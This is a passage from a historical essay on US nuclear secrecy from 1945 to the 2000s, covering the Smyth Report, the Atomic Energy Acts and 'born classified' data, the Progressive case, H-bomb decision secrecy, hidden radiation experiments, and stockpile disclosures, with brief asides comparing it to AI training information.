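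The historian Michael Gordin explains the forecast similarly in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, his book on the years of the American monopoly. Groves, an engineer who had run a vast construction project, thought pure science counted for little compared with advanced engineering. Oppenheimer, who had met several Soviet physicists in the 1930s, rated their abilities much more highly.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the report appeared. That was well within the range the Chicago scientists had predicted and far sooner than Groves had predicted. The timing doesn't prove that the scientists were right about the importance of knowing the general approach, because Soviet spies had also supplied many of the details.

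### What it was worth in Moscow

Before Hiroshima, Soviet leaders already knew a good deal about the American project but were in no hurry to match it. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarizing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who explained that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who later ran the Soviet project, suspected his spies' reports were disinformation meant to lure the country into huge and useless spending. The destruction of Hiroshima was much stronger evidence against that suspicion than any book could be, so it is the more plausible reason for the new Soviet urgency. However, the bombing and the Smyth Report's publication came so close together that dates alone can't separate their effects.

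The report could still help the Soviets decide what to build. In their review of Gordin's book, Schweber and Wellerstein write that the report taught the Soviets "exactly what scope and general direction" a successful program would require. For the people in charge, this partly confirmed what they had learned from intelligence. According to Arkadii Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, was already praising a batch of 237 intelligence documents on plutonium and uranium-235 in mid-1943. But confirmation was valuable to a government that feared its spies were passing on planted information. The American report could also have been deceptive, but outright falsehoods would have been risky because thousands of people who had worked on the American project were going to read it.

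The report could also be shared more widely than the intelligence. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw everything the spies sent, though Kurchatov could show documents to his deputies. A lower-ranking engineer could read Smyth in Russian without learning anything about Soviet espionage. This may have been the report's most practical use, especially for introducing new staff to the subject. It is consistent with Frank von Hippel's reply to Graham, in which he wrote that other countries found the report "pedagogically useful" but had to fill in the details themselves.

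Soviet accounts don't settle how much time the Smyth Report saved. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, said intelligence saved time and helped avoid a failed first test. But *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejects the claim that spies rather than Soviet physicists were responsible for the bomb. That argument is about secret documents, not the published report. Kruglov treats the report mainly as a sign of American confidence that Soviet industry would need at least ten years to build a bomb. Groves did have that confidence, but he and Smyth did not record it as a reason for publishing the report.

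In early 1946, after Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring, Moscow claimed that its attaché had obtained little of value because the same information was already in print, for instance in the "well-known pamphlets of the American Smyth." Moscow had an obvious reason to play down what its spies had obtained. In 2011, with far more of the record open, Bernstein still found it unclear how much the report had sped up the Soviet bomb, because important parts of that project's history remained secret. Chadwick's guess of three months, made before anyone outside the Manhattan Project had read the report, is still reasonable.

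## What happened when nuclear secrecy was written into law?

Groves had meant the Smyth Report to settle what people could say about the bomb project, but within three months he needed more rules. Scientists were asking for more freedom to publish, and contractors, according to OSTI, wanted the army to release reports on their wartime work. On November 2, 1945, Groves appointed a committee of seven scientists to advise him. Its chairman was Richard Tolman, who had checked Smyth's final draft.

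### The Tolman Committee

The other members were Robert Bacher, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Frank Spedding and Harold Urey, who had all played important parts in the project. They sent Groves a first report on November 17. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later helped run the review system, quoted it at length in a 1950 article for *Physics Today*.

The committee doubted that concealing scientific information could make the country safer in the long run. It believed secrecy would give the country an advantage for a few years but slow later research. If war was likely within five or ten years, there were probably good reasons to control much of the information closely, but doing so "would weaken us disastrously for the future—perhaps twenty years hence." Manley thought the members were drawing on their experience of the war, when they had worked under great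 pressure to fill gaps in basic knowledge.

They listed eight reasons for releasing a fact and three for withholding it. Six of the eight concerned progress in science or technology. The other two applied when outsiders already knew the fact or could easily find it through theory or a minor experiment. The reasons for withholding were harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to the government's patents.

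The list did not include the public's need to understand the project, although the rules for the Smyth Report had. Manley writes that public accountability was added to the official criteria in May 1949. The committee mainly wanted scientists to be free to publish, which would not necessarily help voters judge policy. Fluorine chemistry, for example, was valuable to industry but of little use to voters, who had more reason to care about the number of bombs, a fact with no value to chemists.

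The committee then sorted the project's work into three lists:

| List | When to release | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Immediately | General instruments, fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, medical research (including findings from Hiroshima and Nagasaki) |
| Class II | When the international outlook allowed | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, theory of the plants that made fissile material |
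| Class III | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design, production figures, the size of the stockpile |

The committee put the stockpile in Class III so that the President and Congress could decide what to reveal about military policy. It didn't explain how they should take up the question, and in 1950 Manley found that the procedure was still unclear. When Senator McMahon proposed discussing whether to publish the stockpile figures, the President quickly ended the matter with a remark. There was therefore no clear way to release the facts that voters most needed.

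The lists were secret too. The committee thought that anyone who read all of them would get an overall picture of the project, so reviewers received only the parts they needed.

### One document at a time

The review system began in the spring of 1946. The director of a laboratory chose a document, checked it against the guide and made sure that publishing it would not hurt the government's patents. A working scientist who knew the field then read it. If the two disagreed, one of four senior reviewers decided (Manley was the one for weapons). If they agreed, the document went to the army's declassification officer for a final decision. At first the army refused to release anything that the guide did not expressly list as open. Scientists complained that the guide was supposed to leave details to the reviewers' judgment, and the army gave way.

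The senior reviewers first met in August 1946. In a letter that Quist quotes, they warned Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information." They added that even trying to do so for a year or two was not good for the country.

By the end of 1946 the system had released about 500 documents, which many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over in January 1947 and inherited hundreds of thousands more, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a congressional report on secrecy rules for private research. If there were 200,000, releasing them all at the same rate of 500 every seven months would have taken more than 230 years.

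The reviewers spent much of 1946 writing detailed guides. They sped up in 1947, when about 120 of them cleared more than 1,000 of roughly 1,200 documents. Directors presumably sent in the papers most likely to pass, but such a high approval rate still suggests that much of the backlog was secret only because nobody had reviewed it yet.

A faster method was to open whole fields of research, so that papers in them needed no central review. The Tolman Committee proposed this for a few fields in January 1946, but the AEC did not adopt it until 1948. Manley blamed the delay on a postwar panic about anything connected with the atom. With the change in place, 60 percent of the 1,250 papers released in 1949 did not have to go through the central office.

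### Why Congress gave up on a line around basic science

While Tolman's committee worked, Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy. The bill McMahon introduced on December 20, 1945, promised free circulation of basic scientific information and let the government restrict only "related technical information." Its drafters defined basic science to include "all results capable of accomplishment," but not the processes or techniques for accomplishing them.

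This line is hard to apply. A measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons is a result, so the bill would have made it public, but an engineer also needs it to choose a moderator. The fact that a certain method of making plutonium works is arguably a result too, and a rival could learn from it which plant to build. Quist writes that Congress eventually concluded that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable.

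Senators also had practical reasons to want tighter control. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, told them that the Espionage Act did not clearly forbid passing on military information in conversation unless prosecutors could show subversive intent. He added that it did not cover information private people had discovered themselves. Then, in January and February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada.

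In April, McMahon's committee dropped the distinction between basic and technical information. It also retitled the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and made every other goal of the law subject to "the common defense and security." Many members of the House wanted a stricter law. Some called the bill a plot to give the Soviet Union the secret, and a motion to send it back to committee failed by only nine votes. The bill that became law was strict, but it was therefore more liberal than the alternative that could have passed.

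The senators did not expect secrecy to last. Their committee's report described the secrets as mostly facts of nature and warned that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over." They hoped for temporary protection, but the law they wrote set no end date for the secrecy. President Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, less than two weeks before the senior reviewers began writing their warning.

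### Born classified

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data about the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power. Lawyers and officials later described such information as "born classified," a phrase that does not appear in the Act.

If an engineer who has never worked for the government thinks of a cheaper way to separate uranium-235, the idea is Restricted Data as soon as he has it, because it concerns the production of fissionable material. No official has to classify it, whereas an ordinary military document becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. On the AEC's reading of the law, this is true even if the engineer paid for the work himself and used only library books. He may keep his notes, but he may not show them to anyone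 without government clearance. He may publish the idea only if the AEC finds that publication would not harm the country's defense. Without that finding, the idea stays secret indefinitely.

For a comparison with AI, the treatment of private work matters most, because private companies produce nearly all training details.

The Act's test for release was also stricter than Tolman's. If *B* is the benefit of publishing a fact and *H* is the harm, the Tolman Committee would have released it when

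*B* > *H*

but the Act, read literally, allowed release only when

*H* = 0

A measurement that greatly helped medical research and slightly helped a foreign reactor program would pass the first test and fail the second. The AEC's second director of classification said it was hard to conclude that any release would do no harm at all. In practice, the AEC continued to release documents under Tolman's policy, so it did not apply the Act as literally as it could have.

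The definition was so broad that people also avoided subjects they were allowed to discuss. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, quotes Enrico Fermi's 1949 testimony to Congress. Fermi was teaching nuclear physics at the University of Chicago and had a fair idea of what was secret, but he left atomic energy out of the course because he did not want to have to tell a student that he was not allowed to answer a question. If Fermi was unsure where the boundary lay, a physicist who had never seen the guides had little chance of knowing.

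Editors were careful as well. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### The 1954 revision

By 1953 American companies wanted to build power reactors, but the law prevented them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them use Restricted Data if they followed the AEC's security rules. It also required the AEC to keep reviewing what it could release, and added "public understanding" to the reasons for sharing information.

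The 1954 Act also changed the test for release. The AEC now had to find that publication posed no "undue risk" to the common defense, so *H* no longer had to be zero and officials could again weigh it against *B*. Quist credits these changes with the eventual release of much atomic energy information. Congress allowed officials to move facts about the military use of weapons into a second category, Formerly Restricted Data. This information was still secret despite the category's name, but soldiers could see it with an ordinary military clearance.

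Congress kept the born-classified rule. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, had proposed in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" unless it fell into specific categories such as weapons. Congress dropped a clause in the House bill that would have ended secrecy after three years unless officials found a reason to renew it. In 1956 an advisory panel on peaceful uses recommended limiting the rule to weapons. The AEC replied that the existing system had not interfered with its duty to encourage peaceful uses.

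### Private research and KMS Fusion

Neither Act stated whether it covered people with no connection to the government. In 1947 the Attorney General told the AEC that Congress had probably meant to include them. He admitted that this reading had difficulties and suggested adding a few words to remove any doubt. The AEC passed his letter to Congress, which did nothing. For more than a decade the ambiguity hardly mattered, because nearly everyone who worked with Restricted Data had signed a contract or an access agreement.

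In 1960 several companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a machine for separating uranium-235. The AEC feared the machine would make small, easily hidden plants possible. Its staff later drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would have required private researchers to get a permit before sharing their own Restricted Data.

The AEC's lawyers relied on the words "all data," which had no exception for private work. Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department answered in 1965 that controlling private research would have been a drastic step, and that he would have expected the Act to mention it if Congress had meant to take it. The New York City Bar Association agreed and also considered the regulation unconstitutional. Patterson's 1946 testimony is some evidence for the AEC's reading, since he had told senators about this gap, but it doesn't show that they decided to solve the problem this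 way. The AEC put Part 26 aside in 1969 after five years of redrafting.

Late that year KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the AEC about its fusion research, which its subsidiary KMS Fusion later continued. The company wanted to heat small pellets of fuel with powerful lasers until the atoms fused and released energy. The same physics had possible uses in weapon design, so the company's work was classified from the moment it was created.

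Without Part 26, the AEC returned to its 1950s practice of signing contracts under which the government paid nothing and the company accepted security rules. The AEC's general counsel had objected to this approach two years earlier, arguing that governments should regulate by rule, not by private negotiation. But a company that had signed a contract was unlikely to challenge the law in court.

The rule could hold up an inventor's patent application for years, as it did for Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS Fusion. He applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970, and in October the Patent Office put the application under a secrecy order that lasted four years. The office then refused the patent because it considered the invention useful only in a weapon. Brueckner established that it had a peaceful use in June 1980, almost ten years after he applied, when an appeals court overturned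 the refusal. The Energy Department, which had taken over the AEC's secrecy work, supported him in the case.

### United States v. The Progressive

*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with about 40,000 readers, refused to cooperate. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force pilot, to write an article on government secrecy. He had taken only a few science courses in college. Over six months he read public documents, interviewed officials, visited weapons plants and museums, and wrote a description of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government never accused him of stealing or seeing secret papers.

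The magazine sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, who later advised its lawyers and wrote a book about the case. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall that the draft contained ideas new to them, along with serious mistakes and none of the measurements a builder would need. They thought a country starting from the article would still need a multibillion-dollar development program. Most of them considered the article harmless, but one, George Stanford, worried that making the bomb seem less mysterious might prompt another country to start research. The managing editor, Sam Day, answered that the mystery did not stop capable governments and served mainly to keep the public out of the debate.

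Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who gave it to the Energy Department after failing to talk the editors out of publishing it. The editors also submitted the article to the department for an accuracy check. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and proposed cuts and changes. The magazine refused, and the government sued. On March 26, 1979, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued.

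The government conceded that some of the information was already public, but argued that Morland had combined concepts that nobody had published together before. Warren agreed that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in the public record. He added that even where the facts were public, it had taken skill to recognize the relevant ones. It did take skill, but if a writer with little scientific training could do it in six months, a foreign weapons laboratory surely could too. Manley had raised the same objection in 1950, when he wrote that a reasonably active competitor should be willing to make its own compilation.

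During the lawsuit, the government also confirmed what Morland had only inferred. The Secretary of Defense stated in a public affidavit that the article's general principles were correct, although the Energy Department normally refused to comment on such articles to avoid confirming them. When the Argonne physicists complained to Senator John Glenn about the release of such affidavits, the department classified their letter. It lifted the classification in March 1980, one day before a congressional hearing on the case. According to Cheh, the magazine discovered after the ruling that the suppressed information had been available for more than four years in a public government library at Los Alamos.

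In August 1979 Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who had followed the case, sent a long letter on the same subject to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On September 15 the government obtained an order barring a student paper in Berkeley from printing it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the government's list of recipients, published the letter. The government dropped its case on September 17, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue.

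The injunction delayed the article by about six months and cost the magazine about $250,000 in legal fees. It also made the article famous and encouraged others to look for the same information. It seems unlikely to have delayed a foreign government, which could read Hansen's letter as soon as anyone else.

### The House committee's report

The case led a House subcommittee to hold hearings on how the government classified private work. The full committee's December 1980 report made findings on secret patents and cryptography. It found that an agency could keep a private inventor's patent application secret simply because the agency's head believed that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security." No court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The armed forces' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders over 40 years, but inventors had filed only 29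 claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945. The committee also criticized the National Security Agency for asking cryptography researchers not to publish while refusing to tell them why.

The committee reserved its formal judgment on Restricted Data because it had not yet received documents released in the final settlement of the *Progressive* case. In discussing the evidence, however, it wrote that the inquiry cast doubt on the fitness and fairness of classification practices, and that without prosecutions the Energy Department might be left with "a virtually unenforceable Atomic Energy Act." Department witnesses had acknowledged that the Act did not forbid private citizens to possess Restricted Data. The committee added that nobody could require citizens to submit it for review, even if they suspected they had some.

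The department nevertheless told Congress that the law had worked, because the courts had enforced it until someone else published the information. Representative Paul McCloskey asked the department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of prosecution was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true." The threat was most serious for the government's own scientists, who could lose their jobs and reputations without a trial. In September 1980, almost a year after the information had appeared in print, the government announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

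McCloskey introduced a bill to exempt lawfully published information and anything derived from it. The bill would also have limited prosecution of private citizens to those who specifically intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. He thought the existing law frightened honest scientists without keeping the information secret.

### What the courts did not decide

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and American courts are especially reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But Congress had passed no law authorizing such an order, and Justice Byron White suggested that this mattered. The Atomic Energy Act did authorize injunctions, so the *Progressive* case gave the courts a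 chance to decide whether a statute would make the difference.

The government argued that courts should defer to Congress's judgment and that technical information deserved less protection than history. The magazine replied that Congress had never clearly authorized a ban on publishing, that the definition of Restricted Data was far too broad, and that citizens had no fair way to know what was forbidden. A good deal of evidence supported this last argument. When Cheh asked for a list of what the government had declassified, the only one available was more than six years old, and the Energy Department called it obsolete.

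Warren ruled that the law was clear enough and that it covered magazines, but he did not directly discuss the born-classified rule. His order was preliminary, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court could rule. The courts therefore never settled whether the government may forbid a private citizen who has never had access to its secrets to publish conclusions drawn from public sources.

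The Energy Department still claims authority over private work. Under rules it revised in 1998, during a wider push for openness, only the secretary or deputy secretary can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The secretary first used this power in June 2001, on private research into separating isotopes with lasers. Quist's history covers that decision but records no later lawsuit testing whether it was constitutional.

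## What did classification do to public accountability?

Howard Morland wanted citizens to know roughly how a hydrogen bomb worked so that they could argue about nuclear policy. When the United States decided to develop the bomb in the winter of 1949–50, hardly anyone outside the government had the facts they needed to argue about it.

### A seven-minute meeting

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started the debate. Some scientists and officials wanted a crash program to build the "Super," a bomb that would fuse forms of hydrogen and might release a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The AEC consulted its scientific advisers, and on October 30 the eight present, among them Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and Rabi, all opposed an all-out effort.

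The General Advisory Committee (1949) also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. It suggested that the statement should describe the scale of the destruction and explain that the weapon had no known civilian use. The statement could name the bomb's main source of energy but did not need to discuss how to set the bomb off. Unlike the Tolman Committee's lists, this selective disclosure was designed for voters.

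Ten days later the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that guarded nuclear secrets, advised Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). They split three to two against building the weapon but agreed that public discussion was necessary and desirable. They told him that the general principles were too well known for such a discussion to release any secrets, and that the Russians were familiar with the ideas.

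People on both sides made another security argument for silence. Karl Compton, a physicist who favored the bomb, worried that a debate would alert the Soviet Union to the American project. Hans Bethe, who opposed it, thought that an announcement would show that Americans considered the weapon feasible. Bethe (1950) wrote in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* that the decision should have been made "in secret if at all." This worry was sensible, but it stopped mattering once Truman announced his decision. After that, secrecy mainly hid the estimates and the arguments.

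*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the debate over the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, leaked. A senator accidentally mentioned the Super on television, and on November 18 the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. Truman then forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss it publicly. Oppenheimer and Conant, who opposed the bomb, had to keep quiet, while Harold Urey and Arthur Compton, who knew less about it but were not advising the government, could argue for it in public, as several senators did.

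A committee of three senior officials met twice to consider whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. On January 31, 1950, they recommended to Truman that work go ahead, and he approved it in seven minutes. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that the AEC would continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb." He gave no estimate of the bomb's cost or power and did not mention that his scientific advisers had opposed it. The same day, he ordered the AEC to release no further official information without his approval.

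Secrecy probably did not change the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, but it kept a potentially popular alternative out of public view. Galison and Bernstein call the decision virtually inevitable, and a poll taken that week found 73 percent in favor and 18 percent against. But about half of the people polled also wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something similar, a joint pledge not to develop the weapon, and they thought the United States could police it by detecting test explosions. Voters did not know about this proposal. The physicist Herbert York could not describe the advisers' arguments in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* until the 1970s, after the government had declassified their report.

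### Bethe's article

In March 1950 the AEC told its employees and consultants not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb. Bethe, who had led the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, had written about the bomb for the April issue of *Scientific American*. He had circulated a draft among colleagues, and the AEC had seen it.

The historian Alfred McCoy recounts what followed in a 2020 Scientific American article. The AEC sent a telegram to stop the article after the magazine had printed part of the run. Gerard Piel, the editor, asked which passages were the problem, and the AEC replied that any details could compromise national security. The AEC eventually settled for what the magazine's staff called "ritual deletions." On March 20, an AEC agent supervised the burning of the 3,000 printed copies and the melting of four printing plates.

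According to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950), Piel said that some of the deleted information had already appeared in print. The AEC still had a reason to cut it, because a statement that meant little from a journalist could confirm a fact if Bethe made it. Piel's question also put the AEC in the same position as Norris Bradbury with the Philadelphia manuscript, since a precise answer would have identified the sensitive passages. But by then the government knew that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had attended the 1946 Los Alamos conference on the Super, had spied for the Soviet Union. Moscow had probably learned more from him than it could have from a few sentences in a magazine.

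The cuts left Bethe's case against the bomb intact, and in the same month he also made it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He explained there that the radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of a bomb's energy. The area therefore grows as

area ∝ energy^(2/3)

so a thousandfold increase in energy destroys about a hundred times the area. A voter could work that out, but not what the weapon would cost in other bombs. Lee DuBridge, one of the AEC's advisers, had told its chairman, David Lilienthal, in December that thirty atomic bombs could probably do the same job against any realistic target, and that each Super would use up resources for eight of them. Allowing for other costs, he thought it was only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed. His estimate was secret, and it mattered more to the decision than anything the AEC cut from Bethe's article.

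Piel feared that someone in the AEC would accuse his magazine of disloyalty, so he took the story to the *New York Times*, which ran it on the front page on April 1. A few days earlier, Robert Bacher, a former AEC commissioner, had argued in a talk reprinted in *The Hell Bomb* that democracy depends on citizens having "the information with which to make an intelligent decision."

### Secrecy to avoid a lawsuit

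Officials had a plausible, if sometimes weak, security reason for much of their silence about the hydrogen bomb. They recorded a different reason for hiding medical experiments.

During and shortly after the war, Manhattan Project doctors injected plutonium into hospital patients to find out how the body retained and excreted it. In December 1946 a medical officer recommended releasing a report on two of these patients because the declassification guide allowed it. In February 1947 an AEC declassification officer refused. ACHRE, the presidential committee that later investigated the experiments, quotes his explanation in *The AEC's Reaction*. He wrote that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would make a very poor impression on the public, and that without proof of consent the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit."

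In April the AEC made this a general instruction, which the Harvard Crimson's *Official Denied Existence of Gov't Radiation* says Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote. He wanted no document released if it described experiments on people and might turn public opinion against the work or "result in legal suits." He also instructed staff to mark papers on the subject secret.

The AEC was also writing rules for future research. In two 1947 letters, its general manager required evidence of the patient's consent and a reasonable hope that the experiment would benefit the patient. These were good rules for their time, but the AEC also used them to decide which old experiments it could declassify. Experiments that broke the rules stayed secret, including all seventeen plutonium injections performed before the letters. As a result, the patients with the strongest grounds for complaint were the least likely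 to find out they had those grounds.

In 1950 researchers compiled a full report on the injections. It became the basis for widespread safety procedures for plutonium workers, but the public could not get it until 1971. Even then it was available only to people who knew to ask for it.

Reporters brought the radiation experiments back to public attention in late 1993, and in January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) identifies nearly 4,000 federally sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer and are unlikely to have hurt anyone. Some patients died soon after receiving large doses, and some children received doses that raised their risk of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would now accept. Only fragments of the records survive for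 most of the experiments.

ACHRE found that officials had kept information secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and because they worried that public misunderstanding would endanger their programs. It also found that they publicly said secrecy should be limited to national security while privately applying these other criteria. Officials often didn't need to formally classify information to keep it from the public. Around 1950, they told people discussing defense-related medical research to keep the information from the press even though it was not classified. In one program, researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants.

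Doctors had published many of the experiments in medical journals, and since about 1950 the government had rarely classified the existence of a human experiment. The committee accepted that some secrecy had been justified, but it judged that the damage from secrecy and later dishonesty was probably greater than the physical harm from the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). The committee recommended an apology and financial compensation where the government had hidden facts to avoid embarrassment or liability and so kept people from pursuing a grievance.

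Courts gave little help to outsiders who suspected an agency of hiding something. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 let anyone request government records, and amendments in 1974 allowed judges to inspect classified ones in private. Quist reports in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that as of 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld a ruling that rejected an agency's classification claim on its merits. One did so in 1995. Quist expected judges to look even less closely at information covered by the Atomic Energy Act.

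### Why the number of bombs was secret

Quist also describes a case in which secrecy misled voters but had a legitimate purpose. In the 1960 presidential campaign, which he won very narrowly, John F. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The government had evidence from secret flights over Soviet territory that this "missile gap" did not exist. Vice President Richard Nixon could not use that evidence, because releasing even a rough count of Soviet missiles would have revealed to Moscow how much American intelligence could see.

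In 1947, most members of Congress and many of the officers planning for war also did not know the size or readiness of the American arsenal. When the AEC reported to Truman on the stockpile that April, it left the numbers blank in the written text, and Lilienthal read them aloud. No bomb was assembled and ready for use at the time. The government released the official count for that year, 13 bombs, decades later.

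Officials guarded the number closely largely because it was small. American policy in Europe relied on the threat of atomic attack, and a Soviet government that learned the true figure might have taken the threat less seriously. A rival can also infer more about production from a small number than from a large one, because it can compare each year's count with the output of a handful of plants. These were strong security reasons for secrecy, but legislators would have learned from the same number that the country was relying on a weapon it barely had.

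### Publishing the totals

By the 1990s the arsenal was enormous and shrinking, and the case for hiding its size had weakened. The Energy Department released yearly totals up to 1961 during that decade. In May 2010 the Defense Department released the rest, up to September 2009. These are some of the official figures:

| Year | Warheads in the stockpile | When the government published the figure |
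|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 1990s |
| 1967 (the peak) | 31,255 | 2010 |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 2010 |
| 2009 | 5,113 | 2010 |
| 2017 | 3,822 | 2018 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | 2021 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | 2024 |

The stockpile totals let outsiders check what presidents say about disarmament. The number of warheads fell by 1,291 between 2009 and 2017, or about 160 a year, but by only 74 in the next six years, and it grew slightly in two of those six. The totals exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and they do not show the weapons' locations or types, or how many are ready to launch.

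A rival learned very little from the 2010 release. The Federation of American Scientists, a private group that studies nuclear forces, had estimated 5,200 warheads in early 2009, less than 2 percent too high. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well. An error of a few dozen bombs would have been critical in 1947, but it hardly matters against an arsenal of 5,000. The official figure was more useful politically, because American diplomats could cite it when they asked other countries to disclose theirs.

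No law requires the US government to publish the size of its nuclear stockpile, so publication has depended on who is in office. In 2019 the first Trump administration refused to release the figure for 2018 and gave no reason. The Biden administration published the missing years in 2021, then released nothing more until July 2024. No newer total seems to have appeared, so in 2026 the latest official count is about three years old. The United States and Russia also stopped exchanging counts of deployed warheads in 2023, and New START, the last treaty under which they had exchanged them, expired in February 2026.

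Plutonium accounts allow a different kind of check. In 1996 the Energy Department published a balance sheet covering fifty years. The government had produced or acquired 111.4 metric tons, and 12.0 tons had left the inventory:

111.4 − 12.0 = 99.4

The department gave the remaining stock as 99.5 tons, with the small difference due to rounding. About 3.4 tons had gone into explosions and another 3.4 into waste. A further 2.8 tons were "inventory differences," the gap between the recorded and measured amounts. Nobody had shown that any of it was stolen, and much of the gap probably came from poor early measurements and material stuck in equipment. But 2.8 tons is a lot of plutonium, and once the figure was public, legislators and people living near the plants could ask the department to explain it.

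The balance sheet revealed little about current American capacity, because the United States had stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988. A total like this shows a program's scale without explaining its methods, and a published figure for training compute would do the same. The department updated the account in 2012, giving a stock of 95.4 tons for 2009. It finished a similar history of highly enriched uranium in 2001 but did not release it until 2006, after the Federation of American Scientists had pressed for it.

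### High fences around narrow areas

The plutonium figures came out of the Openness Initiative, which Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary started in December 1993. At the first press conference, she disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the United States had never announced, about a fifth of all its tests. Soviet seismologists had probably detected many of them and so knew more about them than the American public did. O'Leary argued that the Department of Energy could not regain public trust while it hid its past. The department needed that trust to get local cooperation in cleaning up its contaminated sites.

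In 1995, a National Research Council committee reviewed the department's policy and argued for openness on grounds a security officer could also accept. It recommended "high fences around narrow areas," meaning very strict protection for a few kinds of information and much less for everything else. Guards and reviewers have limited time, and people who see secret stamps on harmless documents stop taking the stamps seriously. The advice is persuasive as long as officials can agree on which information needs strict protection, but Tolman's and Groves's advisers had found that difficult fifty years earlier.

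Clinton's executive order of April 1995 applied some of this thinking to government secrets in general. According to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, the order required officials to be able to identify the damage a disclosure would cause, a rule that President Carter had introduced and President Reagan had dropped. The order also automatically opened old historical records unless an agency could justify an exemption. It did not cover Restricted Data, which could be released only under the procedures of the Atomic Energy Act.

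In 1997 a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation, but one whose rules the people affected could not read. It unanimously proposed a law under which most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them, and nearly all after thirty. Congress never passed the law, which would have fixed the main weakness of the Openness Initiative, its dependence on the goodwill of one secretary.

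### Back through the boxes

Critics thought the releases had gone too far, and they had a good argument about how agencies were carrying out the 1995 order. The State Department and the armed forces were opening millions of pages with reviewers who were not trained to recognize nuclear weapons information. McMillan and Abelson had made the same kind of mistake with their neptunium letter in 1940. A document's age is also a poor guide to its danger because, as the critics pointed out, an old weapon design may be obsolete in the United States but a great advance for a country that has none.

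In 1998 Senator Jon Kyl and his allies won an amendment that stopped agencies from automatically opening records until reviewers had checked them for nuclear information, normally page by page. Only records highly unlikely to contain such information could skip the check. The next year, amid allegations of Chinese spying at American weapons laboratories, Congress extended the search to records that agencies had already released. Energy Department teams began searching boxes at the National Archives that historians had been using.

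The National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, reported the results in 2006. The teams had spent $22 million surveying about 200 million pages and had withdrawn 6,640, or roughly one in 30,000. About $3,300 per withdrawn page might be reasonable for information that would help someone build a weapon, but most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, such as the past numbers and locations of weapons.

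Reviewers had also begun blacking out figures that officials had once announced. In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the United States had 54 Titan missiles and 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Thirty-five years later the government was treating both numbers as secret, although a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union had frozen the American total at 1,054.

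## How much did secrecy slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

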